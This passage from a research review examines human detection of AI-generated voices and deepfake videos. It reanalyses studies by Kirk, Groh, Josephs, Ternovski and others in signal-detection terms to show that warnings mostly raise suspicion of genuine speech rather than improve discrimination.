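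Some of these cues may still carry information. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites linguistic research that found useful cues in pitch, pauses, breath and the small bursts of air in consonants. But teaching people to rely on one cue is risky. Warren and colleagues describe a bank that trains its call-centre staff to treat audio flaws as the main sign of a fake. The staff might catch more fakes, but they would also turn away more real customers with bad phone lines.

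### Has the false-positive rate risen?

The most direct evidence comes from Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). They reran an online game, first described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), in which players judge one clip at a time and learn the answer after each. Players caught 72.9% of the fakes in the 2021 study and 71.2% in the 2026 study, but the share of genuine clips they rejected rose from 27.3% to 35.9%.

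Players rejected genuine clips more often in the later game, by 8.6 percentage points. By the formulas, about five of those points come from being worse at telling real from fake, and fewer than four from being readier to say "fake". Müller and Choong conclude instead that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes and have become more distrustful of real speech. But sensitivity fell from 1.21 to 0.92, while the threshold moved from 0.00 to −0.10. Had players kept their neutral threshold, they would have caught about 68% of the fakes in the later game and rejected 32% of the genuine clips. The hit rate held nearly steady because players became a little more suspicious just as the fakes became harder to hear.

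Even that may reflect the recordings more than the public. The earlier game used 13 speech systems from one collection, while the later one used 138, mostly from other collections, and drew its genuine clips from three sources. Warren's listeners rejected between 3% and 23% of genuine clips depending on the collection, so a change of 8.6 points could easily come from the choice of clips. The game also presents the fakes that players find hardest more often than the easy ones. If the later fakes were more convincing, they would have made the genuine clips around them harder to recognize, as the clones did in Lavan's experiments. Anyone could join the game, so its players were self-selected rather than a representative sample of the public.

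Comparing separate studies is harder still. Mai's listeners rejected 32% of real voices and Barrington's rejected 33%, even though the fakes were much better in the later study. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that accuracy varies dramatically between experiments, which differ in their synthesisers, clip lengths and types of synthesis.

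A clean test of whether listeners reject more real voices over time would involve playing the same real and fake clips to similar listeners every few years. The two experiments on Lavan's clones come closest so far. Listeners in October 2024 rejected 38% of the real voices, and Ivory's later group rejected 44%. But Ivory's listeners were younger on average, heard each clip only once, and had practised on labelled fakes beforehand, so the six-point difference may have nothing to do with when the experiments took place.

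## Telling listeners to be careful, or telling them what AI voices can do

The listeners in those tests all knew that some voices were fake, so we can learn little from their answers about what a particular warning adds. Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, compared messages directly. When he told people how well AI can speak in Scottish accents, they answered "human" less often. When he only warned them about AI deception, he found no measurable effect. Even the message about accents seems to have made people more willing to say "AI" without helping them tell AI voices from human ones.

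### Why a local voice passes for human

Kirk had first noticed that listeners tended to answer "human" in *Eh? Aye!* (2025). Male speakers recorded six everyday phrases in Scottish Standard English and in Dundonian Scots, the dialect of Dundee, where "The dog had five puppies" becomes "The doag had fev puppies". Kirk then used AI software to give each speaker a new voice, and listeners judged whether each recording was produced by a human or AI. Because the software altered recordings of real people, the fakes probably kept much of a Dundonian's pronunciation and timing. They show that AI can disguise a dialect speaker's voice, which is easier than producing the dialect from a typed sentence.

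The 100 mostly Scottish listeners in the first experiment scored 57%, and 100 people from southern and eastern England scored 52%. Abertay University's *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects* describes these figures as the share of genuine voices correctly identified. They make more sense as overall accuracy, because listeners who tended to answer "human" should have got well over half of the genuine voices right. If so, sensitivity (d′) was roughly 0.35 for the mostly Scottish group and 0.1 for the English group, so neither was good at telling genuine voices from AI ones.

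The Scottish listeners leaned towards answering "human" mainly when the voice spoke in Dundonian dialect. Dialect affected how much evidence they needed before answering "AI", but had no significant effect on how well they could tell real voices from AI ones.

Kirk attributes this to what people expect of technology. Voice systems have long handled Scottish speech poorly. In an interview with Quinn in *Too Authentic to be Synthetic*, Kirk asks why people would expect technology to speak like them when it has never recognized their speech. He calls such expectations MINDSET, short for "Minority, Indigenous, Non-standard, and Dialect-Shaped Expectations of Technology".

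This explanation fits the English listeners less well. They had no more reason than the Scots to expect a machine to speak Dundonian, but their lean towards "human" was more even across the two varieties. Perhaps listeners lean towards "human" because a voice sounds like their neighbours, not because technology rarely uses the dialect. The English listeners may also have been too unsure of both varieties to treat them differently.

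### Two experiments with messages

Kirk (2026), in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, tested whether a short message could change the assumption. Each of the two experiments had 150 Scottish participants. Those given a message read it before they began sorting voices into human and AI, and all the messages were about AI voices in general.

In the first experiment, a message describing AI's ability to produce authentic Scottish accents and dialects significantly reduced "human" answers. Kirk also wrote a "negative" capability message, which presumably played this ability down. If people already assume that machines can't talk like them, such a message should change little.

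The second experiment introduced a warning about the risks of AI deception. Some participants read only this warning, and others read it with the message about AI's abilities. Only the combination had a measurable effect.

Kirk told Quinn that "warning them to be careful does nothing", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. If he divided the 150 participants evenly between the two messages and a group that received no message, each group had about 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A significant result for one message and a non-significant result for the other also don't show that the two messages differ in effect.

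A more basic reason the warning might have failed is that the sorting task had already primed everyone to think about AI voices, so a warning that these voices can deceive added almost nothing. Many participants may not have known, however, that AI can sound like someone from Dundee. Kirk's result is therefore useful evidence about what to tell people who are already judging a voice, but much weaker evidence that warnings fail on people who answer the phone without thinking about AI.

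The successful message could also have worked as a hint about the test. Participants who have just read that AI can do Scottish accents may guess that they are about to hear AI-generated ones. They would then answer "AI" more often during the task, but they might not be more suspicious of a phone call a month later.

### More suspicion, same hearing

Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* states that the messages made people more cautious but no better at telling human from AI voices. In signal detection terms, the threshold for saying "AI" fell while sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same.

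The university presents the benefit as fewer people mistaking Scottish-sounding AI voices for real ones. But d′, which measures how well listeners tell real voices from AI ones, did not change, so listeners must also have mistaken more real Scottish voices for AI.

How many more real speakers listeners reject after a warning depends on how readily they called voices fake before it. Quinn writes that the messages "pretty much" doubled how often people recognised synthetic voices. If d′ stayed fixed and the threshold fell, the share of real speakers people rejected would have more than doubled, because false positives always grow by a larger factor than hits in that case. Suppose listeners with the d′ of 0.35 implied by the 2025 scores catch 25% of AI voices before reading the message and 50% afterwards. Their false-positive rate would rise from 15% to 36%. For every 100 AI voices and 100 real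 ones, they would catch 25 more fakes and reject 21 more real people, so their accuracy would rise only from 55% to 57%.

The experiment may have been too small to detect a slight gain in d′. The message could also improve judgments without helping listeners hear the difference between real and fake voices. Listeners who need more evidence to call a Dundonian voice fake than a standard one are using dialect as a clue, which is useless in a test where both varieties include fakes. If the message led them to ignore dialect, their answers would become more consistent across the whole set, but with a d′ this low the improvement would be small.

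Kirk argues for messages partly because, in words Quinn quotes, training people to distinguish AI voices reliably may be "nearly impossible, not to mention costly". The evidence from speech mostly supports him. The labelled examples that Mai and colleagues played to their listeners hardly helped, and *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but not their ability to tell those voices from real ones. Teaching people about the visible flaws in fake images is different, because a picture stays still while they inspect it.

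### The same recordings under different instructions

In the interview with Quinn, Kirk says of his listeners, "It's not what they're hearing, it's what they're believing." Speech researchers had seen something similar long before AI voices were good. They commonly ask people to rate how natural a synthetic voice sounds, from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). In *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014) suspected that these ratings depend on what people think "natural" means.

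The researchers used only recordings of human speakers. In the first test, 32 people rated 120 sentences, half from unscripted conversations and half read aloud. One group was asked to rate how natural each sentence was. The other groups got the same instruction with either "if you were having a conversation" or "if somebody was reading aloud" added.

The conversational and read sentences in that test had very different wording, so the researchers ran another test with 30 people. A woman read aloud from a transcript of her own earlier remarks, so the conversational and read versions had the same words. The participants also read written sentences and transcripts of speech without hearing them, and rated them by imagining someone saying them.

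| Average naturalness rating | No addition | "Conversation" | "Reading aloud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test: read speech | 2.98 | 2.62 | 3.67 |
| First test: conversational speech | 4.23 | 4.04 | 3.74 |
| Same words: read speech | 2.79 | 2.99 | 3.36 |
| Same words: conversational speech | 4.29 | 4.09 | 4.07 |
| Text only: written sentences | 3.36 | 2.73 | 3.76 |
| Text only: transcribed conversation | 3.72 | 3.81 | 3.07 |

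In the first test, a few words of instruction moved the average rating of identical recordings of read speech by one point. The effect was much smaller when the two kinds of speech had the same wording, and for read speech it was no longer statistically significant. It was large again when there was no sound. The instructions therefore seem to have mainly changed which sentences people thought suitable, with much less effect on how the voices sounded to them.

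Kirk's message probably works in a similar way. Listeners hear the Dundonian pronunciation clearly, and the message changes what they think it proves. Dall and colleagues asked listeners how natural a voice sounded, not whether it was real, so their experiment supports this explanation only by analogy. Their ratings also help explain the high false-positive rates in listening tests. Studio recordings of people reading aloud averaged below 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and many tests use such recordings as their genuine speech.

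### Is it worth doubting more real callers?

Kirk accepts that awareness campaigns may lead to more false alarms. In Abertay University's account of the 2025 study, he gives the example of a customer who mistakes a genuine call from the bank for an AI voice. He thinks a lower risk of fraud justifies the extra false alarms.

The case for warning listeners is stronger than the unchanged d′ suggests, because believing a fake call can do much more harm than doubting a genuine one. Abertay University cites figures from UK Finance, the banking trade body, showing that victims of deepfake scam calls lose £595 on average and that some lose more than £13,000. Someone who doubts a genuine call from their bank can hang up and dial the number on the back of their card.

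Whether the message is worthwhile depends on what share of calls are scams. Suppose that 1% of calls are AI scams and that the message has the effect worked out above. Out of 10,000 calls, listeners would suspect 25 more of the 100 scams and about 2,080 more of the 9,900 genuine calls, or about 83 more genuine calls for each extra scam. If every unsuspected scam cost its victim £595, the message would be worthwhile as long as doubting a genuine caller cost less than about £7. But most people don't fall for a scam call just because the voice sounds human. If one in six complied, roughly the share who said they would or might in the simulated calls of Heiding and colleagues, the break-even cost would be a little over £1. The time taken by a quick call back could be worth about that much, and refusing to deal with a genuine caller could easily cost more.

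Nobody knows the real base rate. The university cites a Starling Bank survey in which 28% of UK adults said they had been targeted by voice-cloning scams. But people who can't recognise an AI voice would struggle to know whether they had been targeted, and 46% hadn't heard of such scams.

The calculation also treats all genuine callers alike, although the message is about Scottish voices. Before the message, Dundonian speakers benefit from other Scots' readiness to believe that they are human, which is mostly correct, since nearly everyone who speaks Dundonian on the phone is still a person. If the message only removes that advantage, they end up no worse off than people who speak standard English. If it goes further, a nurse or council worker from Dundee would have more trouble being believed than a colleague from Edinburgh, on top of the trouble they already have with voice-recognition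 systems. Which of these happened depends on how far the threshold moved for each variety.

Calling back on a known number avoids most of this problem, because it works equally well however the caller sounds. Telling people what AI voices can do may persuade them that they need to make this check. But Kirk measured only how listeners labelled short phrases, so his experiments don't show whether telling them this makes anyone check or refuse to pay.

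### A threatening briefing that changed little

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tried three other ways of making listeners more or less trusting, and none had a reliable effect on its own. The 47 American participants played moderators for an invented social media platform. They listened to 20 clips with everyday background sounds, such as street noise, and marked any stretch that sounded artificial. Five clips were authentic, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed real and synthetic speech.

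Some participants read that they were evaluating a groundbreaking communication technology, while others read that a malicious group was targeting the platform's users. Participants saw a picture before every clip, and some saw only pleasant pictures while others saw only unpleasant ones. Half the time, at random, a clip carried the label "This originates from a verified source", whether or not the speech was real.

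Participants who read the threatening briefing marked about two percentage points less of the fake speech than those who read the reassuring one, with a margin of error from about 11 points less to 7 or 8 points more. Since participants marked only 19% of the fake speech overall, the threatening briefing could have increased the amount they marked by more than a third without the study detecting it.

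Erscoi and Kinnunen also tested how the three cues affected only hits and ratings of the voices, not false positives. A briefing that lowered the threshold for calling a voice fake should have raised hits as well as false positives, so their result is slight evidence against a lower threshold. But without false-positive rates for each briefing, nobody can tell whether the threatened moderators wrongly marked more real speech.

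The researchers acknowledge that asking people to hunt for fake passages made everyone suspicious, which probably weakened the effect of the cues. Even the reassuring briefing hinted at AI by introducing the audio as the product of a new technology. The study therefore compared two groups of listeners who were both alert to fakes, as Kirk's second experiment did. In both studies, describing a threat added little to what the task had already revealed.

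The overall detection figures are also easy to misread. Participants marked 8.3% of the running time of fully synthetic clips as fake, and 3.6% of the running time of authentic ones. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the first figure as below chance, but someone who placed marks at random would mark both kinds of clip equally often. By the formulas, the two figures give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 1.6, which is a very high threshold. The figures are also shares of time, scored in windows of a fifth of a second, rather than shares of clips, so a listener who recognised a ten-second clip as fake and placed a single flag in it would get credit for only about 5% of it. When the researchers pooled everyone's marks, all five synthetic clips came out as partly fake, and four of the five authentic clips came out as real.

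Participants marked 11.4% of the genuine passages as fake in clips that mixed real and fake speech, three times the share in fully authentic clips. Some of that difference arose because the scoring extended every mark by a fifth of a second on either side, so marks on fake speech could spill into the real speech next to it. The rest may be the same effect that Lavan and colleagues found with whole recordings, where genuine voices became harder to recognise as genuine alongside good fakes.

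The participants also rated each voice on qualities such as how mechanical, expressive and clear it sounded. On these ratings, the authentic and fully synthetic clips were about 1.5 standard deviations apart, nearly four times the separation in their marks. There were only five clips of each kind, so this gap may partly reflect which speakers and recordings the researchers picked. Like the players in Brno who attributed a clone's poor sound to the phone, some of these moderators apparently heard that a voice was odd but still did not mark it as fake.

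## Political speeches judged with and without a question about authenticity

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) differs from the studies by Kirk and by Erscoi and Kinnunen because it also tested people who had not been asked to look for fakes. It reports five experiments on 2,215 Americans, using short political speeches, mostly by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Four of the experiments asked about authenticity, and the fifth asked only what came to mind. People caught roughly three quarters of the fakes they saw as full videos when asked about authenticity, but voiced suspicion of about a third when they were not. Most of that gap looks like a difference in how suspicious people had to be before they said so.

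### What people manage when asked

The core set contains 32 speeches averaging 21 seconds, half of them fabricated. To make the first fakes, the team wrote scripts, recorded professional impressionists reading them, and used software to match the politician's lip movements to the words. Half of the speeches, both real and fake, clashed with the public's perception of the speaker's views, so the content was a poor guide to whether a speech was real.

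In Experiment 1, 501 people knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each one whether it was genuine. They were right about 57% of the transcripts, 64% of the silent videos, 81% of the audio clips and 86% of the videos with sound. For the videos with sound, they caught 87% of the fakes and mistook 15% of the genuine speeches for fakes, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.16 and a threshold (c) close to zero.

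Experiment 2 was harder because the 302 participants got no feedback and did not know the share of fakes, and the team had improved the videos. People caught 83% of the fakes that used an impressionist but 72% of those with a synthetic voice, and they judged 14% of the genuine speeches from the core set to be fake. The fake that fooled the most people was a synthetic Trump talking about his respect for women. The genuine video they doubted most was an open-microphone recording of Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, which is close to the kind of recording a politician might want to disown.

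Viewers therefore leaned towards believing when the fakes were better (c was 0.25 for the synthetic voices). Two newer studies of people judging known speakers found a similar tendency. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) accepted 27% of manipulated clips overall, while in one category of clips they rejected only about 10% of the genuine ones. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people identified real videos of well-known figures more reliably than deepfakes, and the paper suggests that recognising a face may make viewers overconfident.

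Experiment 4 isolated one source of this trust. Its 206 participants heard real speeches in either the politician's own voice or an impressionist's, and judged which voice they were hearing. Some heard only the audio, while others also saw the real footage.

| | Impressionist identified | Real voice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 85% | 24% | 1.72 | −0.17 |
| Sound with real footage | 75% | 16% | 1.68 | 0.17 |

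The footage barely changed how well people could tell the voices apart, but it made them more willing to believe both. A warning might make people less willing to believe either.

### The same speeches without the question

For Experiment 5, Groh and colleagues told 200 new participants that they would see the kind of material people find on social media. Each participant got ten speeches, about half of them fake, as transcripts, audio, silent video or full video. The fakes all had synthetic voices. After each speech, participants answered the question "What comes to mind after watching the following video?" (or listening, or reading). They had to spend at least 30 seconds on each speech and write at least 50 characters. Three of the researchers each marked whether every answer expressed suspicion that the speech was fake, and they went with the majority judgment.

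| | Suspicion of fakes | Suspicion of genuine speeches | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| Silent video | 17.5% | 6.0% | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% | 1.10 | 1.01 |

(The silent-video row comes from regression tables in the paper's preprint, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), which the team revised in January 2024. The last two columns follow from the percentages.)

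People sometimes think of fakery unprompted, and with full video they are far more likely to do so when the speech really is fake. The audio results don't clearly show the same difference, because each figure rests on roughly 250 answers and chance could produce a gap as small as the one between 13.0% and 8.6%. This fits the voice-message game in Brno, where one player in 31 thought of an artificial voice.

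In Experiment 3, Groh and colleagues asked viewers whether these same videos were authentic, and d′ was about 1.5, compared with 1.1 without the question. If viewers kept a d′ of 1.1 but lowered their threshold to zero, favoring neither answer, their hit rate would rise from 32% to 71% and their false-positive rate from 6% to 29%. In Experiment 3, the hit rates for full video were 72% and 81%, and the false-positive rates were 20% and 27%. The question may have made people look more carefully, but a lower threshold would account for most of the extra hits.

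This calculation assumes that everyone in Experiment 5 weighed up each video and required strong evidence before reporting suspicion. Perhaps, as Levine's theory suggests, most of them never considered whether the videos were real. If 42% of viewers did consider it, and judged as well as the participants in Experiment 3, the group would have reported suspicion of 32% of the fakes and about 10% of the genuine videos. The second figure is a little above the actual 6%, but people who are only mildly suspicious may not write it down. The averages are not enough to determine whether everyone had a high threshold or most people never considered the question.

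### One obvious fake as a warning

As an attention check, every participant in Experiment 5 also saw a crude deepfake in which a man's face and glasses change shape, and 86.5% of the answers about it expressed suspicion. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw it before the ten speeches and the rest saw it afterwards. The first group had therefore seen an example of a fake before judging the speeches, although nobody had told them that more might follow.

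The example raised suspicion of fake speeches by 7.4 percentage points (p = 0.057) and suspicion of genuine ones by 6.3 points (p = 0.001). These increases are almost the same size, so the p-values don't show that the example affected only the genuine speeches. The estimate for fakes is less certain because people's reactions to fakes varied more, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 15 points.

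The starting levels matter more, because suspicion of genuine speeches began much lower than suspicion of fakes. In the regressions in Groh and colleagues' preprint, suspicion of genuine speeches among people who had not yet seen the crude fake was between about 2% and 5%, depending on the format, and averaged about 3%. An extra 6.3 points roughly tripled that average. Suspicion of fakes started at about 14% on average, so an extra 7.4 points raised it by only about half.

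By the formulas, these averages correspond to a fall in the threshold from 1.47 to 1.05 and a fall in d′ from 0.76 to 0.51. If only the threshold had changed, the same rise in false suspicion should have come with a rise of about 15 points in suspicion of fakes. The example raised suspicion of fakes by only half that much. But 15 points is just inside the margin of error, and if false suspicion really rose by only 3 points, the low end of its interval, a small gain in skill is even possible. There is good evidence that suspicion increased, but no sign that detection improved.

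Groh and colleagues interpret their result more favourably, writing that it supports research in which educational material about misinformation techniques helped people tell trustworthy videos from untrustworthy ones. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with an effect that was almost the same for real and fake speeches. People also learn little from a grotesque face about how to spot a competent lip-sync, whose flaws are much smaller.

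It may have taught people where to look, since those who had just watched a face melt might have begun inspecting faces. The increase was largest for silent video, where suspicion of fakes rose from about 10% to 25% and suspicion of genuine clips from 1% to 12%. Suspicion of fake audio barely changed, from 12.8% to 13.3%. Each of these groups had only about 125 answers, so the pattern is only suggestive.

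The 32.4% and 6% in the table combine both halves of the sample, including people who had already seen the crude fake. Among those who had not yet seen it, the figures for full video were about 27% and 3%, which are better estimates of what unprimed viewers notice.

### What the free answers can miss

Answers to an open question record only what people choose to write. Someone who found Biden's mouth slightly odd and his policy outrageous might write only about the policy. A viewer can also assume a clip is fake and respond to it as a joke. Both would count as unsuspicious, so the true share of viewers who had doubts is probably higher than the table shows.

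The opposite error is also possible. "I don't believe this" can mean that Trump never said it, or that he said it and was lying. The coders struggled to tell these meanings apart. Two coders each found suspicion in 11% of answers, and the third found it in 22%. All three agreed on it in 9% of answers, two agreed in another 3%, and only one saw it in a further 11%. Counting answers marked by any coder, instead of those marked by a majority, would nearly double the suspicion measured in the study.

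Coders also generally agreed more on full video than on transcripts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 between pairs of coders for full video, but from 0.35 to 0.72 for transcripts. This makes sense because a viewer can point to lips that don't match the words, while a reader can only say that the statement sounds unlike Trump. Part of the advantage of video over text may therefore be that visual suspicions are easier to put into words and to code. This can't explain the whole advantage, since people also did much better with video when they only had to choose between "real" and "fake".

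Groh and colleagues consider Experiment 5 much closer to social media than their other experiments. It is, but participants stopped for 30 seconds after every clip to write down a thought, which few people do when scrolling through a feed. Watching ten speeches by the same two politicians, some with statements they would never make, could also arouse suspicion. In these respects, the experiment probably overstates what people notice on social media.

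### When most of the speeches are fake

Experiment 3 varied the share of fakes. Its 1,006 participants each judged 20 speeches, of which either 4 or 16 were fake. They didn't know the share, and they learned the answers only at the end. Participants who saw 16 fakes were less likely to call any given speech fake than those who saw 4. They were right about genuine speeches 7.2 percentage points more often and right about fakes 5.8 points less often.

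The regressions in the preprint give enough detail to work out the rates for each format:

| Format | Share fake | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 20% | 54% | 38% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Transcript | 80% | 53% | 33% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Silent video | 20% | 66% | 40% | 0.66 | −0.07 |
| Silent video | 80% | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Audio | 20% | 69% | 34% | 0.91 | −0.05 |
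| Audio | 80% | 63% | 32% | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Video with sound | 20% | 81% | 27% | 1.52 | −0.13 |
| Video with sound | 80% | 72% | 20% | 1.43 | 0.13 |

Sensitivity went up in two formats and down in the other two, but the threshold was higher in the mostly fake condition in all four. The paper reports no significant effect of the base rate on "discernment". That is correct for overall accuracy, but the base rate did change how people answered.

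Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high share of fakes and so hold back from answering "fake". That fits the condition in which most speeches were fake, but it explains less well why people in the other condition gave that answer so readily. Perhaps both groups, repeatedly asked "Fabricated or Authentic?", assumed that the test contained a fair number of each and shifted their answers towards an even split. For full video, they answered "fake" 38% of the time when 20% of the speeches were fake, and 62% of the time when 80% were. Lavan's listeners likewise gave about the same share of "AI" answers however convincing the fakes were. Contrast could also explain the pattern, if a fake stands out more among genuine speeches and a genuine speech seems more convincing among fakes.

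### When fakes are rare and viewers learn the answers

Experiments by Josephs and colleagues seem to contradict this. The researchers showed silent 12-second clips of strangers' faces to groups of about 180 people, changing one condition at a time from the baseline. For one group, only a fifth of the clips were fake. Another group saw each clip for two seconds. A third had to count the odd numbers in a string of digits flashing on the video, and a fourth watched heavily compressed, blurry versions.

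| Condition | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, half fake | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| One fifth fake | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| Two-second clips | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Counting digits | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Blurry clips | 66% | 40% | 0.67 | −0.08 |

(For blurry clips, the paper prints a d′ of 4.57, which is also an effect size from another of its tables. The 0.67 follows from the two rates.)

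All four changes made people miss more fakes, but for different reasons. Short clips, distraction and blur mainly made fakes harder to tell from genuine clips. Blur also made people reject far more genuine clips, much as bad sound made some players in Brno call real voice messages fake.

In both studies, the base rate of fakes affected the threshold for saying "fake" much more than it affected sensitivity, but the threshold moved in opposite directions. Josephs's viewers said "fake" less readily when fakes were rare, whereas Groh's participants said it less readily when fakes were common.

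The most likely reason is feedback. Josephs's viewers learned the answer after each of 100 clips, so those shown few fakes could see that "real" was usually right. A viewer gets the most answers right by setting c at ln[(1 − *b*)/*b*]/d′, where *b* is the base rate. If a fifth of the clips are fake and d′ is 1.19, that is about 1.16. The viewers moved in the right direction but reached only 0.48, less than halfway. Groh's participants could rely only on their own uncertain judgments, and their thresholds moved slightly in the wrong direction. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2023), in *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence*, the preprint of their paper, add that feedback probably inflated their detection rates by helping viewers learn what to look for.

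Feedback wasn't the only difference between the two studies. Groh's participants judged famous men making political statements, and saw a fifth as many items. Groh and colleagues also compared base rates of 20% and 80%, with no group at 50%, so the two studies overlap at only one base rate. To settle the matter, a study would need to show the same set of clips at several base rates and give feedback to only some viewers.

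Ordinary viewers are in some ways more like Groh's participants, since they seldom find out whether a clip was real. But even 20% is far above any plausible share of fakes in the news. Groh and colleagues cite estimates that false news of all kinds makes up only a fraction of a percent. If people can't learn the base rate from experience, their threshold for calling a clip fake will depend on their guess at that rate, and a general warning may make the guess less accurate.

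Marking the fake itself avoids this problem, provided that the mark is accurate. Josephs and colleagues also tested software that exaggerates the flaws in a fake until the face ripples and warps, but leaves genuine clips alone. Viewers then caught 95% of the fakes, whether these made up half of the clips or a fifth, and rejected only 2% or 3% of the genuine ones. Changing people's minds was harder. In a second study, viewers judged a clip and then saw either the distorted version or a line of text with the software's verdict, which was always correct. The distortion worked better than the text on the harder fakes, but even with it, people were right only 64% of the time. Those who had been surest of their first answer were the least likely to change it, however good they were at the task.

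## Three kinds of warning attached to videos

Platforms and news outlets usually warn viewers in words, rather than by distorting the fake's face as Josephs and colleagues did. They may say only that deepfakes exist, that the clips viewers are about to watch include one, or that a particular clip is one. A general warning contains no information about the clip on the screen, so it can improve detection only if it makes people look harder and they find signs of a fake. A flag on a single clip gives viewers the answer, if the flag is correct and they believe it.

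### Telling viewers that deepfakes exist

Much of what the public hears about deepfakes amounts to a general warning. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow searched five popular American news sites for articles about deepfakes. They found about 11,700 results, some of which they acknowledge were irrelevant, and 62.5% contained words such as "threat" or "danger". In 2020 they ran two online experiments on how such warnings affect people who then watch a politician speak.

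Study 1 had 1,396 participants. An actor playing a candidate promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half the participants watched the real recording and half watched a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a message headed "WARNING" above the clip. The message said that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, and that a computer could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

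The survey asked whether the clip was a deepfake only at the end, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The warning raised the average answer by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The effect was larger for the real recording, the opposite of what a warning should do, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). By a rough calculation from that p-value, the warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by at most about a tenth of a point more than it raised suspicion of the real recording.

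This looks like a lower threshold with no gain in sensitivity, but Study 1 was a poor test of sensitivity. To make the deepfake, the team trained a face-swapping model on other footage of the same actor and laid the synthetic face over his own, so the fake showed the same man giving the same speech. Unwarned viewers could not tell it from the original, and a warning can't help people find flaws they can't see. The experiment is good evidence that a warning makes viewers suspicious, but much weaker evidence that it never improves detection.

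Uneven dropout is a smaller worry. Of the people who got the real recording without a warning, 4.9% quit before the end, compared with 1.8% of everyone else. If the more suspicious people quit, the rest of the unwarned group would look too trusting. Ternovski and colleagues accounted for this by basing their confidence intervals on the worst answers the missing people could have given. There were too few dropouts to explain the result. Even if every unwarned dropout would have strongly agreed that the recording was fake, and every warned one would have strongly disagreed, the effect would only fall from 0.73 to about 0.5.

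Study 2 used a genuine clip of a real politician. In a 2002 debate, Mitt Romney, a Republican then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, which is unusual for his party. The 1,925 participants, who all knew he was a Republican, watched this clip, about half of them with the same warning above it. Ternovski and colleagues did not make a fake video of Romney, for ethical reasons, so this study measures only doubt about genuine footage.

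| Was the clip a deepfake? | Disagreed | Neither | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfaked candidate, no warning | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfaked candidate, warning | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Genuine Romney, no warning | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Genuine Romney, warning | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

If agreement counts as a verdict of "fake", the warning added 11 points to the hit rate in one study and 10 points to the false-positive rate in the other. Each change corresponds to a fall of about 0.3 in the threshold. The changes can't be combined into a d′ because they come from different clips, but both would be expected if the warning only made people more willing to say "fake".

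The doubt also changed what people believed about Romney. The warning lowered the share of participants who answered "true" when asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points. When participants had to name three facts about him, the warning did not change how many mentioned abortion, but 3.1 points fewer described him as pro-choice. The 14.1-point drop is larger than the 10.4-point rise in people who called the clip fake, so some viewers seem to have stopped relying on the clip without concluding that it was a deepfake.

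### Why the effect may be smaller outside the survey

The warning was worded generally, but it appeared directly above the only clip in the survey, so participants might reasonably have suspected that clip. They watched it immediately and answered within minutes. Ternovski and colleagues point out that people usually hear about deepfakes from a news source and may not see a politician on video until much later. In that time the effect could fade, or repeated coverage could strengthen it. They also note that their samples were not representative, that Romney is not a typical Republican, and that they tested only alarmist messages. Advice that teaches people what to look for might work differently.

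A later experiment did not find the same rise in suspicion. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments from the University of Bristol. In the second, run in April 2023, Americans watched what looked like a secret recording of a local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw it with another man's face swapped in. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the clip was a deepfake, again from −3 to 3.

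A general warning ("Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", with a short explanation) hardly changed belief that the fake clip was fake, which went from 0.27 to 0.18. Belief that the genuine clip was fake fell from 0.33 to −0.18. With about 40 people in each group, that fall could be chance, but it would be surprising if the warning really raised the rating by even the 0.26 points found in the Romney study. One possible reason for the difference is that unwarned viewers of the bar scene already leaned slightly towards "fake", whereas unwarned viewers of the deepfaked candidate averaged −0.4. By 2023, viewers may also have already known what the warning told them.

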